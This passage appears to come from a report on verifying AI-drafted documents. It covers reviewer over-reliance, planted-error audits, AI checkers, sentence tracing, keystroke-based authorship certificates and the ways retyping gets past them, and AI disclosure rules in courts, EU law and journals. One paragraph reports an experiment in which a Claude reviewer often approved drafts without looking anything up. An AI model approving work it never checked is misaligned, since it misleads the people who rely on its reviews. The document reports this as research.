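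*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With a standard display that listed the agent's steps and summaries of them, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface, built for the study, spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A reviewer might therefore still miss the error in C2, which is the kind of assumption such an interface would list. A reviewer's confidence, which some forms record, is also poor evidence that the check was good.

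### Measures that might help

Software can make people decide before they see the AI's answer, which psychologists call a *cognitive forcing function*. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of a tool for literature reviews, cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which such interventions reduced over-reliance. Ben could look up the year's ridership himself and enter "41,287,000" before the software shows him C1. Unlike a tick, that entry would contain something he could have got only by opening the table.

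Naming the exact source passage should also help, though the evidence is less direct. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that explanations can make people rely on an AI more, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. Citing "Cell F14" makes a claim much easier to check than citing "the agency's website". The case for requiring a written reason comes mainly from professional practice, such as the auditors' rule that workpapers must support each conclusion.

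A firm can also plant known errors and see how many its reviewers find. Suppose it plants $S$ errors in a draft and Ben finds $s$ of them, along with $n$ genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the estimated number of genuine errors in the draft is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{nS}{s}.$$

If Ben finds 6 of 10 planted errors and 3 genuine ones, the estimated total of genuine errors is $3 \times 10 / 6 = 5$, so about two remain. This estimate is too low if planted errors are easier to spot than genuine ones. If Ben catches only 30% of genuine errors, there were ten and seven remain. The firm also has to log every planted error and remove it before release, or the council could receive a false figure.

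Planted errors can also measure how much a record helps a reviewer. In one test, *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gives the same AI auditor reports containing the same corrupted claims, with and without the log of the research behind them, so that any difference in the errors it catches comes from the log.

### When a second model's check counts

AI systems already check a good deal of work, and they can be useful. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). In a separate test, it found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, doing best on formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). An entry such as "AI check, no problems found" would therefore be weak evidence that a paper had no mistakes, and someone would still have to check which flags were correct.

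A second checker helps only by catching errors the first one missed. If each of two checkers misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of them. If they miss the same errors, 30% still get through.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured this overlap by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and running leading models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93 because their misses only partly overlapped. Pooling would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The missing weekends in C2 are a similar error, because no word in the sentence is visibly out of place.

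Agreement between checkers is a less reliable sign than it seems. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) had two people and an AI judge assess the same 60 outputs of an AI application without seeing one another's verdicts. The two people agreed on 83.3% of them. But when most outputs are acceptable, two reviewers who wave nearly everything through will agree most of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this:

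$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The two people's kappa was only 0.359, which implies that they would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance. The AI judge agreed with one person on 80.0% of the outputs (kappa 0.444) and with the other on 73.3% (kappa 0.149). The AI judge belonged to the same model family as the system it judged, so the researchers could not rule out shared bias.

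As well as sharing training with the model that wrote the text, a checking model may see the same conversation and so inherit that model's assumptions. The reviewer agent in *COWRITER*, by Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026), avoids this by reading only the current document and the writing goal, and it can look things up in the sources. A checker that reads another tool's verdict first may defer to it, a risk that *Trusting the Tool* investigates in models that search code for security flaws. Two checkers that consult the same faulty source will both approve a faulty claim, as happened with Loi's lab book.

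AI reviewers may also do no checking at all. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, reports an experiment in which a Claude model reviewed AI drafts that quoted companies' financial statements. The model could look up any line of a statement, but almost every review checked either nothing or everything. The switch came near the point where checking became worthwhile, given the costs stated in the prompt. In one part of the experiment, whenever a review looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure (20 of 20 cases). The study did not test people, but it shows why the harness should log lookups, since an approval reached without any is worth little.

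If Ana uses a second model to check C3, the check entry should give the model's name and version, whether it was given the drafting session, and which pages it opened. The model's verdict may change if somebody runs the check again. But if the entry quotes the sentence in section 14 that requires a hearing, any reader can compare that sentence with the Act, and the entry becomes a reading check that doesn't depend on the model.

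### Tracing sentences to their sources

Finding the supporting sentence is a research problem in its own right. In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) set models the task of matching each sentence of a text with the source sentences behind it and naming the relationship:

- *Quotation*: the sentence copies all or part of the source.
- *Compression*: it paraphrases or summarises the source.
- *Inference*: it follows from the source, or generalises it or makes it more specific.
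- *Others*: anything else, including a sentence that contradicts the source.

Ben could use these labels to decide where to spend his time. He can check a quotation at a glance, but he has to follow the reasoning behind an inference, and he needs to correct a contradiction at once. C3 would probably be a compression of section 14. C2 would have no good match because its figure appears in no document, so Ben would know to look for a calculation instead. The false sentence about *Perconti* would have had no match in the decision it cited.

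To build their test, the researchers used three search methods to collect candidate source sentences and kept those that at least two methods had found. OpenAI's GPT-4o then chose among the candidates and labelled them, and eight graduate students corrected its work. The students spent about 510 hours on 5,199 sentences, or nearly six minutes per sentence. They added sources that GPT-4o had missed, including the sentence giving the number of books in a library.

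On a shared tenth of the examples, the students agreed fairly well about which source sentences mattered (kappas from 0.60 to 0.74) and less well about the relationship (0.49 to 0.62). A label such as "inference" is therefore best read as one person's opinion. The researchers also tested 11 language models and found that the models had to search for candidate sentences first to get good results, and that larger models were better at naming the relationship.

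A program that traces sentences after the writing is finished may find text that supports a claim but isn't the text the writer used. For example, it might match C1 to a newspaper article that repeated the agency's figure. Recording the article as the origin of C1 would be wrong, and recording it as a check would be weak support because the newspaper could have copied the number from the same table.

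## Certificates that a person did the typing

C4, Ana's recommendation, has no source that Ben could check, and its origin entry depends partly on her word. Several developers want to support such entries with a certificate that a person composed the text. They rely on *process evidence*, data about how someone produced a text, such as keystrokes, pastes and prompts. This evidence does not depend on style, so in principle it does not count against a person who happens to write like a chatbot.

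A certificate that a person did the typing could mean that a person rather than a program pressed the keys, that the typist was composing rather than copying, or that the typist was the named author rather than someone the author had hired. Existing systems are fairly good at distinguishing people from programs but much weaker at distinguishing composing from copying, and most do not try to establish who was typing.

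### Humanly

Unlike Grammarly Authorship, the open-source platform Humanly, which Zhu and colleagues built, has its own editor, so it can also control what the writer may do. A certificate comes about in four steps:

1. **Rules.** The person who sets the task, such as a teacher, chooses from 14 groups of settings. The teacher can switch AI off, allow only polishing, allow only chat, or allow everything, and can also block pasting or set a time limit. Humanly saves the settings with the session, so a later reader knows which rules applied.
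2. **Event log.** The log sorts activity under 27 labels, including deletions, pastes, AI insertions and leaving the workspace. Five of the labels are warnings that the software derives from other events, such as text that accumulates unusually fast.
3. **Frozen session.** When the writer finishes, the software fixes the end of the session and calculates how much of the final text the writer typed, pasted or got from the AI. The log and a replay of the writing cover the same session.
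4. **Signature.** Humanly's server signs selected fields of the certificate.

The signature means the evidence comes from the platform, not from the writer. But anyone can run their own copy of Humanly. If Ana's firm did, its own server would sign her certificate, and the city would have little reason to trust that certificate more than the firm's other logs.

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 30 people in each of three roles: setting a task, writing, and reviewing a certificate. On a five-point scale, the reviewers averaged 4.36 on questions about fairness and trust. The writers were the least positive, averaging 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety about the recording, and some were uneasy about how much the software recorded. The reviewers gave opinions on prepared screenshots, and nobody tested whether they would have noticed a misleading certificate.

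A second study tested an optional detector that estimates from typing rhythm and editing whether a person or a program is typing. Human participants and an AI agent, OpenAI's Codex operating the browser, wrote short answers to an English-test question. After the researchers removed unusable sessions, 17 human and 20 agent sessions remained. The detector flagged none of the human sessions and 17 of the agent sessions (85%). Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random agent session higher than a random human one, was 0.994.

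Zero false flags is a good result, but 17 people are too few to establish a low error rate. If the true rate of false flags is $p$, the chance that 17 people in a row escape is $(1-p)^{17}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/17} \approx 0.16.$$

At 95% confidence, the detector's false-positive rate could therefore be as high as about 16%. Suppose a teacher used the detector on 200 essays, 10 of them typed by agents. At a 16% rate, it would flag about 30 honest students and 8 or 9 of the agents' essays, so fewer than one flag in four would be right. At a 1% rate, it would flag only about two honest students. The high AUROC suggests that the true rate is well below 16%, but the researchers would need about 300 human sessions without a false flag to show it is below 1%.

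### Witnessd

In *Witnessd*, David Condrey (2026) of the company Writerslogic describes software meant to tie typing more closely to a document. The software adds a delay of 0.5 to 3 milliseconds to each keystroke, too short for the typist to notice. It calculates each delay from a secret number for the session, the document's current hash, the time, the previous delay and a few rough details of the typing. Anyone with the secret can recalculate the delays and check them against the recorded drafts. If someone later substituted a different draft, the delays would no longer match.

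Two further parts deal with time. A *verifiable delay function* is a calculation whose steps must run one after another, so extra computers cannot speed it up, although checking the answer is quick. It shows that a minimum amount of time passed between checkpoints, the points where the software records the document's state. Outside timestamps set the latest possible date for the record. Condrey reports about 50 milliseconds of computing per checkpoint, so a forger could quickly redo a whole session's calculations unless the software ran many more of them.

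Witnessd also compares the keystrokes that reach the word processor with those the keyboard reports. Keystrokes generated by ordinary software reach the word processor, but the keyboard does not report them.

Condrey ran 31,000 trials of the delay method. All 1,000 genuine records passed and all 30,000 forged ones failed. The trials tested whether the cryptography would reject records forged without the secret. They did not test it against people trying to cheat. The secret is stored on the computer of the writer, who has the most reason to cheat. Condrey acknowledges that someone with deep enough control of the computer can extract the secret and forge a record.

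The stated aim is to make doubters be specific, not to prevent forgery. Instead of just saying that a document might be backdated, a critic would have to allege, for example, that somebody with administrator rights set the clock back between 14:00 and 14:47, which an expert could investigate. That would make disputes more orderly, but it also puts the burden on the doubter, who may have no access to the computer. The Horizon defendants were in a similar position. A doubter could also allege that the writer typed out a chatbot's answer, which takes no technical skill. Condrey accepts that someone who does this gets valid evidence.

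### Signs of composing

Composing might still leave traces in the typing itself. Someone composing tends to pause before a difficult phrase to think of it, while someone copying already has the words, so their speed depends mostly on their fingers. In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) measures this with the *cognitive load correlation* between the difficulty of each word and the length of the pause before it. The correlation is 1 if harder words always follow longer pauses and 0 if there is no relationship.

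Condrey gives typical values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. These values come from different typing datasets, with different people doing different tasks, so part of the gap may be due to those differences rather than to composing. Condrey lists as future work a study in which the same people both compose and copy.

The largest test used essays by 4,971 writers. A simple statistical model used seven typing measurements, one of them an approximation of the correlation, to distinguish real sessions from faked ones. Given one of each, it identified the real one 83% of the time. The fakes ranged from plain pasting to expert forgery of the timing, but none came from an ordinary person retyping a text. The result shows that typing contains useful information, but 83% is too low to support an accusation.

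### Proving it without showing the typing

A detailed typing record reveals a lot about the typist. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a customer could prove that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, applies this to writing. Every 30 seconds the software creates a checkpoint from three things:

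- the result of a *sequential work function*, a calculation that has to run step by step and takes a known minimum time;
- about a dozen measurements of the typing during those 30 seconds;
- a hash that reflects the latest edits.

At each checkpoint, the software combines the typing data and the draft under a key produced by a slow calculation called the work function. It links the checkpoints in a hash chain, so a forger who changed the typing data or a draft would have to redo that calculation from that point on.

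The software then proves that the typing measurements fall within the normal human range, that sampled steps of the calculation are correct, that the times are in order, and that the edits match the hashes. For an hour of writing, creating the proofs took 23.4 seconds on a laptop, and checking one takes about 8 milliseconds.

The systems differ greatly in what they reveal:

| System | What the verifier can see | What stays hidden |
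|---|---|---|
| Humanly | Rules, activity log, replay of the writing | Anything done outside the editor |
| Witnessd | Time of each keystroke, which of eight keyboard zones it came from, hashes of drafts | Which key the writer pressed, wording of drafts |
| Cognitive signatures | Pauses, rounded down to multiples of 5 milliseconds | Which key the writer pressed |
| Zero-knowledge attestation | Pass or fail for each checkpoint, claimed duration, hashes | Typing measurements, exact times, drafts |

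Condrey measured the speed of the proofs but only simulated the attackers. Three of the five simulated types passed the range check almost every time because they knew or could learn its limits. Extra checks on how the measurements relate to one another would stop all five in the simulation, but no outside team has attacked the system, and no study has tested it with people writing. Condrey acknowledges both gaps and sets out a plan to address them.

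Condrey has also proposed the approach to the IETF. *Proof of Process*, a draft from February 2026, describes evidence that does not capture the document's content or the keystrokes used to type it. A later version, *Cryptographic Proof of Process (PoP)* (Condrey, 2026), is an individual submission rather than an agreed standard, and was due to expire on September 16, 2026.

### Retyping

A person can ask a chatbot for an essay and type the answer in by hand. The resulting certificate is accurate, because a person did press every key. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, found that 34 people retyping AI essays varied their typing rhythm about as much as people who were composing, with a difference of 0.14 standard deviations.

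Detectors that use editing data as well as typing rhythm do better. Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, took 500 good essays by online workers and paid other workers to copy them word for word. The best model made 3 mistakes on 300 test essays. The original writers deleted an average of 115 words, compared with 17 for the copyists, and went back to insert text far more often.

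The copyists in that experiment were following instructions and had no reason to disguise their copying. The model also misclassified some genuine writing as copying. Those writers had made few or no insertions and, in one case, no deletions. The researchers could not rule out that these essays came from an AI, but the writers may have planned well and typed fluently. A detector like this one is most likely to wrongly flag people who think before they write. It would also flag someone who typed up their own handwritten draft.

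*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested more realistic cheating. Students first answered questions unaided, then retyped or paraphrased ChatGPT's answers. The researchers scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cheating that the detector catches. The best F1 was about 91% for retyped answers, and scores ranged from 76% to 87% for paraphrased ones. Detectors trained on two other typing datasets scored at most 72% on these students. By comparison, flagging every answer would score 67% if half were copied.

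Some of those detectors also used features of the text, such as spelling mistakes and word length, so part of their success may have come from style. This weakens the main advantage of process evidence, which is that it should not depend on how a person's prose sounds. Mehta and colleagues warn that false flags could lead to unjustified accusations.

Condrey's zero-knowledge system also checks for retyping, based on how much a writer revises. At the chosen setting, it would reject 4.1% of genuine writers and accept 6.3% of retypers. In a class of 200 with 10 retypers, it would flag about 8 honest students and 9 retypers. These figures are uncertain because the retypers were simulated and because Condrey's papers give different sizes for the dataset behind the setting, 143 writers in one and 10 in another. The check also needs edit statistics that the proof does not hide. Condrey acknowledges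 that the check fails on mixed writing, in which a person composes some passages and takes others from a chatbot.

A writer can also get around these checks by dictating a chatbot's answer or reading it from a phone beside the keyboard. As Zhu and colleagues point out, Humanly records that someone left the workspace but not which website or device they used, and it does not count a glance at a phone as leaving. A hired typist can also do the typing. The zero-knowledge system shows only that some person wrote the text, because identifying the person would undo much of the privacy it provides.

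None of these methods could provide much evidence about C4 in any case, because it has only 12 words, and two of the three detectors that Mehta and colleagues tested analyse 1,000 keystrokes at a time. Ana's four sentences total about 300 characters. A certificate could cover a long report as a whole, but not its individual claims.

### Whether faking is expensive

Supporters reply that a certificate is good enough if faking it takes as long as honest work. Condrey estimates that retyping a 1,500-word document with believable pauses would take 30 to 60 minutes of preparation and calls this comparable to writing the document from scratch, but nobody has tested the estimate.

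The available figures suggest that cheating would still be quicker. Crossley and colleagues gave their writers 30 minutes, and the better essays averaged 365 words, a pace at which 1,500 words would take about two hours. An average typist, at the 52 words a minute that Condrey cites, could copy 1,500 words in 29 minutes, so even with the preparation a cheat would finish in 60 to 90 minutes. If nothing checks whether the typist is composing, the preparation is unnecessary and cheating takes about half an hour. Someone who could not have written the document at all gains even more.

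The sequential work functions do not change this comparison. They slow down a forger who wants software to produce an hour's typing record in a minute, but they don't slow down a person who retypes an essay, because that person is already working in real time.

The argument from cost is stronger for bulk writing. One typist would need about 320 hours to type ten thousand 100-word product reviews, which a program could post in minutes. The cost rises in proportion to the number of words, as Condrey notes, so certificates could make fake reviews much less profitable. But certificates would do little to protect a single valuable document. At $20 an hour, a typist would charge about $10 to copy a 1,500-word report, a negligible expense for a consulting firm facing a lawsuit.

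### Surveillance

Typing data can reveal things unrelated to authorship. Condrey cites a study that classified emotional states from typing with 77% to 88% accuracy, and says typing can show signs of early Parkinson's disease. In the zero-knowledge paper, Condrey supports the Parkinson's claim with a 1986 review of copy-typing, which looks like the wrong source. The paper on cognitive signatures cites a 2016 study of typing and early Parkinson's.

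*Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024), a paper on cheating in online exams, explains that a person's writing process is distinctive enough to serve as a biometric. Comparing typing patterns could expose a hired typist, but only if the institution kept a typing profile of every writer, the kind of database that privacy advocates worry about most.

Zhu and colleagues warn that recording could become routine surveillance and that institutions might treat certificates as a shortcut to discipline. They recommend that writers know what the software logs, who can see the logs and how long they are kept. In the paper on cognitive signatures, Condrey goes further and argues that students should choose whether to take part, should not lose marks for refusing, and should have an alternative such as an oral defence. The zero-knowledge paper, however, assumes that institutions will require the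 evidence and treats a missing proof as a failure. However little such a certificate reveals, it is hardly voluntary if going without one counts against the writer.

### Disabled and unusual typists

Condrey lists many people whose typing may mislead these systems, including people with motor impairments, people who use screen readers or braille displays, children, older people, and people writing in a second language or a non-Latin script. When someone selects letters with eye movements, the pauses depend on the device rather than their thoughts. Condrey offers no measurements for these groups, but cites the most relevant data, a 2024 study of keystroke detectors in large writing assessments. It found negligible differences in fairness between demographic groups, apart from a small effect of gender.

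The range check in the zero-knowledge system shows how the errors could concentrate on unusual typists. Each of 12 measurements has to fall within three standard deviations of the human average. If typing followed a bell curve, each would do so 99.7% of the time, and if the measurements were independent, all 12 would pass together about 96.8% of the time. An hour of writing has 120 checkpoints, and Condrey's security calculation supposes that a forger has to pass every one while honest writers always pass. But if honest writers' results varied at random, the chance that one of them passed all 120 would be

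$$0.968^{120} \approx 0.02.$$

Real results do not vary so randomly, because a person with ordinary typing habits usually keeps them for the whole hour. Most people would pass nearly every checkpoint, and most failures would come from people who type differently. Relaxing the limits would help them but also let more forgeries through. In Condrey's simulation, widening the range from two standard deviations to four lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 91.5%.

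Condrey also suggests measuring each person against their own normal typing. That is fairer, but the institution needs a sample of everyone's typing, which brings back the privacy problem. This method also doesn't help people who dictate, because they may press no keys. They need another way to show their work. The oral defence that Condrey suggests may be the better test for everyone, since a student who has only retyped an essay may be unable to explain it.

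## Rules that require disclosure or records

Ana keeps her record by choice, but courts, regulators and journals now require many writers to produce at least part of one. A rule may require a *disclosure*, which is a statement that the writer used AI and perhaps where; a *certification*, in which a named person vouches for having checked the result; or a *retained record*, which the writer stores and somebody else can inspect. For a claim like C3, Ana could disclose the assistant's help and certify the citation without anyone having opened the Transit Act, and an inspector could discover this only from a retained record.

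### Standing orders

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases ChatGPT had invented, and federal judges began to regulate AI through *standing orders*, a judge's instructions to everyone who appears in their court. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes a typical policy from May 2025. José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires lawyers and people representing themselves to identify the AI-generated portions of a filing, name the tools and certify that they have checked every citation. Anyone who fails to comply risks a fine or referral to the state bar, which disciplines lawyers.

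Under such a policy the judge learns which paragraphs came from a tool, but not how anyone checked them. A few judges also require lawyers to address checking. In a survey of these orders for the blog Drug & Device Law, Yeary describes one by Judge Cronan in New York, who requires a detailed account of the steps taken to verify what the tool produced. Judge Olvera in Texas requires a person to check AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. These two orders come closest to requiring a record of the check. Other judges forbid AI. Judge Newman in Ohio bans its use in preparing any filing, except for search engines and Microsoft's office programs.

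It is hard to say how many such orders exist. The law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, had 145 entries in mid-2026 under "Requires Disclosure and/or Verification" and five under "Prohibits Use of AI". But not every entry is a standing order. Of the 12 Pennsylvania entries with the disclosure label, six concern a single case or litigant, and another only reminds lawyers of duties they already had. If other states' lists look similar, the number of standing orders that require disclosure is well below 145.

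New disclosure rules keep appearing. In October 2026, the Superior Court of Cherokee County, Georgia, began requiring disclosure of AI use in motions after lawyers in a murder case used AI to draft theirs, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026).

### Prompts kept for the judge

Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco, is unusual in requiring filers to keep records of their AI use. They must identify the tools they used to draft text and keep track of which portions the tools drafted, in case the court asks. A separate confidentiality clause, which EDRM (2026) quotes, requires anyone who uses an AI tool to keep "records sufficient to establish and corroborate their compliance", such as a record of every prompt. In May 2026 Kang applied these provisions to 28 related lawsuits over video games.

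Saved prompts can show whether a lawyer pasted the other side's confidential documents into a chatbot, but not whether anyone read the cases the chatbot cited. Lawyers have reason to dislike having to save them, because a prompt can reveal their strategy. US law generally protects such preparatory material from the opponent as *work product*. A person quoted in Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* predicted that people who have to save every prompt would object on that ground and advise against using AI at all. A judge could reduce the problem by inspecting the prompts privately.

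### Florida drops disclosure

Florida's courts tried requiring disclosure of AI use but abandoned it within five months. The Eleventh Judicial Circuit, which covers Miami-Dade County, set out its first version of the requirement in *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Anyone who used generative AI to prepare a filing had to disclose it on the filing, certify that they had independently verified all facts and citations, and accept full responsibility. In *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, Benjamin, a Miami-Dade judge, defended the order, arguing that it reinforced lawyers' existing duties and did not prohibit AI.

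The January order had no exception for small uses, so a lawyer who asked a chatbot to fix commas had to make the same statement as one who had it write the whole brief. On May 19 the circuit replaced it with *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), which exempted two kinds of use:

- **Editing.** Filers did not have to disclose AI that they used only for grammar, spelling or clarity, provided that they had written and verified the substance.
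- **Research.** Filers did not have to disclose the use of AI legal research platforms for routine research, for retrieving authorities or for checking citations.

The editing and research exemptions are convenient, but they leave gaps in disclosure. When Saha and colleagues asked models to polish a text, the models sometimes added content, so a lawyer could honestly claim the editing exemption for a brief that contained an AI's argument. The research exemption covers the use most likely to introduce a false citation. Filers still had to verify everything, but they would not have had to tell the judge that AI was involved.

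The replacement lasted less than a month. On May 28 the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) barred local courts from requiring AI disclosures or certifications, starting June 15. The chief justice called the local orders reasonable but thought they had created a patchwork of rules. Under an amended statewide rule, everyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A judge can punish a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit Courts withdrew their own order on June 1 in *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026).

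Florida kept the sign-off and dropped the origin entry, as the Linux kernel's developers did. The new rule usefully covers invented citations regardless of their source. It may not cover a brief that correctly cites a real case but misdescribes it, as the Delaware lawyer's did with *Perconti*. Texas has proposed a representation that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). A holding is what a court decided, so that wording fits the *Perconti* mistake better.

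### California requires it

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on September 30, 2026. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) gives the law's starting date as January 1, 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), contains two duties related to records.

The statute requires a lawyer who uses generative AI to disclose that to the court for all documents submitted to it. It has no exception for using AI to check spelling or do research, and it does not require the lawyer to name the tool or mark the passages where it was used. A firm could therefore satisfy the wording by putting the same sentence on every filing, but a judge would learn almost nothing from it about any particular brief.

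The second is stricter. No paper filed in a California court may contain a citation that a lawyer responsible for submitting it has not personally verified. This includes citations copied from an old brief or supplied by a junior colleague. The Delaware lawyer, who left the check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, would have broken this rule. But the statute doesn't require anyone to record the verification, so a court that doubts a citation was verified would have to question the lawyer, as Will did in Delaware.

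The citation duty is in a section on sanctions. Under that section, a court can impose a sanction only if the filer has not withdrawn or corrected the paper within 21 days of notice, or within another period that the court sets for an opponent's motion. A lawyer who promptly replaces an invented case may therefore avoid sanctions under that section. The disclosure duty is in a different code, among the professional duties of lawyers, so the State Bar would presumably enforce it through discipline.

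### Whether disclosure stops false citations

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer's signature already certifies that existing law, or a reasonable argument for changing it, supports the filing. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues against disclosure rules on the grounds that a lawyer who recklessly ignores Rule 11 will ignore a second certificate too, and that a court can discover a missing disclosure only after the false citation is on file. As evidence, it cites more than 1,500 US cases in three years.

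The count shows that the rules have not ended the problem, but it is weak evidence that they do nothing, because the cases come from courts with and without such rules and lawyers' use of AI grew throughout the period. Individual cases can also mislead. In August 2025 Karoline Mehalchick, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, fined a man $1,000 for an invented citation. He was representing himself and had once been a lawyer. Her standing order required him to identify the AI-written portions and certify his authorities, but according to Ropes & Gray she took over the case after he had filed the document, so the order can hardly have influenced what he wrote.

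The best reply comes from Yeary, who sees the disclosures as tools for the opposing side. A lawyer who reads that AI drafted part of a brief knows where to look for errors and can use the certificate to challenge the filing. On this view, the rule makes errors easier to find and punish, even if it makes nobody more careful. Its weakness is that the people most likely to file invented cases may be the least likely to disclose. A rule may still be useful against them later, as when a Pennsylvania court ordered a litigant who had misquoted several authorities to identify the tools and the AI-written passages in all his future filings.

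Nobody seems to have compared otherwise similar courts with and without these rules. A researcher could do this in Florida, where some circuits required disclosure until the requirement ended statewide in June 2026, and others did not. The researcher could sample filings from both groups of circuits before and after that date, check every citation, and compare how the error rates changed.

The National Law Review article proposes requiring proof instead of disclosure. Lawyers would upload a copy of every case they cite, and the filing system would reject any brief with a copy missing. An invented case has no genuine text to upload, although someone determined to cheat could have an AI write one. Another article in the National Law Review proposes linking each citation to an authoritative source, which would be harder to fake. Neither method would catch a real case that doesn't support the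 argument, but both would let the judge and the opponent quickly read the case.

Disclosure also burdens honest filers. Some legal scholars told Law360 that disclosure orders might discourage useful applications of AI and raise barriers for people without lawyers. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, added that lawyers who practise in several courts are more likely to make mistakes when each judge has a different order.

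### Published text in the European Union

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it did so. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Amendments that the EU adopted in 2026 gave AI companies a few extra months to start marking the output of their existing systems, but did not extend the deadline for publishers.

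The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A publisher can therefore substitute a check and a sign-off for the origin entry. Suppose Ana's city were in Europe and the firm published her report after Ben had reviewed it. If the firm accepted editorial responsibility, readers would see no label, even though the assistant wrote three of the four claims.

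The Act does not define how thorough the review must be, so the firm could argue for the exemption even if Ben had merely skimmed the report. A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is supposed to make the exemption easier to verify. The European Commission published the first draft in December 2025. It would have required a publisher relying on the exemption to keep:

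- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility;
- an overview of the people and procedures assigned to the review;
- the date of review and approval;
- a reference to the approved version, such as a file name or web address.

The Commission planned to finish the code in mid-2026, and publishers should follow the final text, which may differ from the draft. The draft's list is a sensible minimum. Its most useful item is the reference to a version, which would show that an approval given on March 12 did not cover Ben's later edit to C2. A hash would be a better reference than a web address, since the page behind an address can change. But the list applies to the document as a whole, so the firm could supply every item without recording that nobody had checked C3.

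### Logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act requires much more detailed records when an AI system could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Its *high-risk* category includes systems that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess eligibility for public benefits. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, track each system's performance after release and monitor its operation.

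For most systems the Act leaves the exact contents open. It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Their logs must include at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data that produced a match;
- the people who verified the result.

The last item is a check entry in law, though it records who did the verifying and not what they compared.

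The provider (the company that supplies the system) and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for a dispute. Ana's report went out in March and the city complained in June, but the city could easily have waited a year, until the first full bill for the buses arrived. Other laws may require a longer period, and a cautious firm would keep its logs until the time limit for lawsuits has passed.

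These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Even then, they probably would not apply to Ana's assistant, because writing a report on bus services is not on the list.

Companies that breach the logging duties or Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

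### Research papers

Medical journals rely mainly on disclosure. Many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which wants authors to state at submission whether they used AI and to describe how in the paper. Authors should report help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with data or analysis in the methods section. A chatbot cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The computing society ACM has a similar rule on authorship, and *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) notes that ACM counts intentionally manufactured references as falsification.

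The disclosure statement that the publisher Elsevier introduced in 2023 is typical of what authors provide. Authors fill in the name of the tool and their reason for using it. The rest is fixed text in which they declare that they reviewed and edited the content "as needed" and take full responsibility, so an author who decided that no editing was needed could truthfully sign the statement.

Some authors disclose more detail. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), a paper on AI-supported scholarship, lists several uses of AI in its disclosure statement, including translation, language editing, eliciting counterarguments and testing whether the argument is coherent. The author also reports verifying the facts and citations. Readers can learn from this what kinds of help the author had, but not which counterarguments came from a model.

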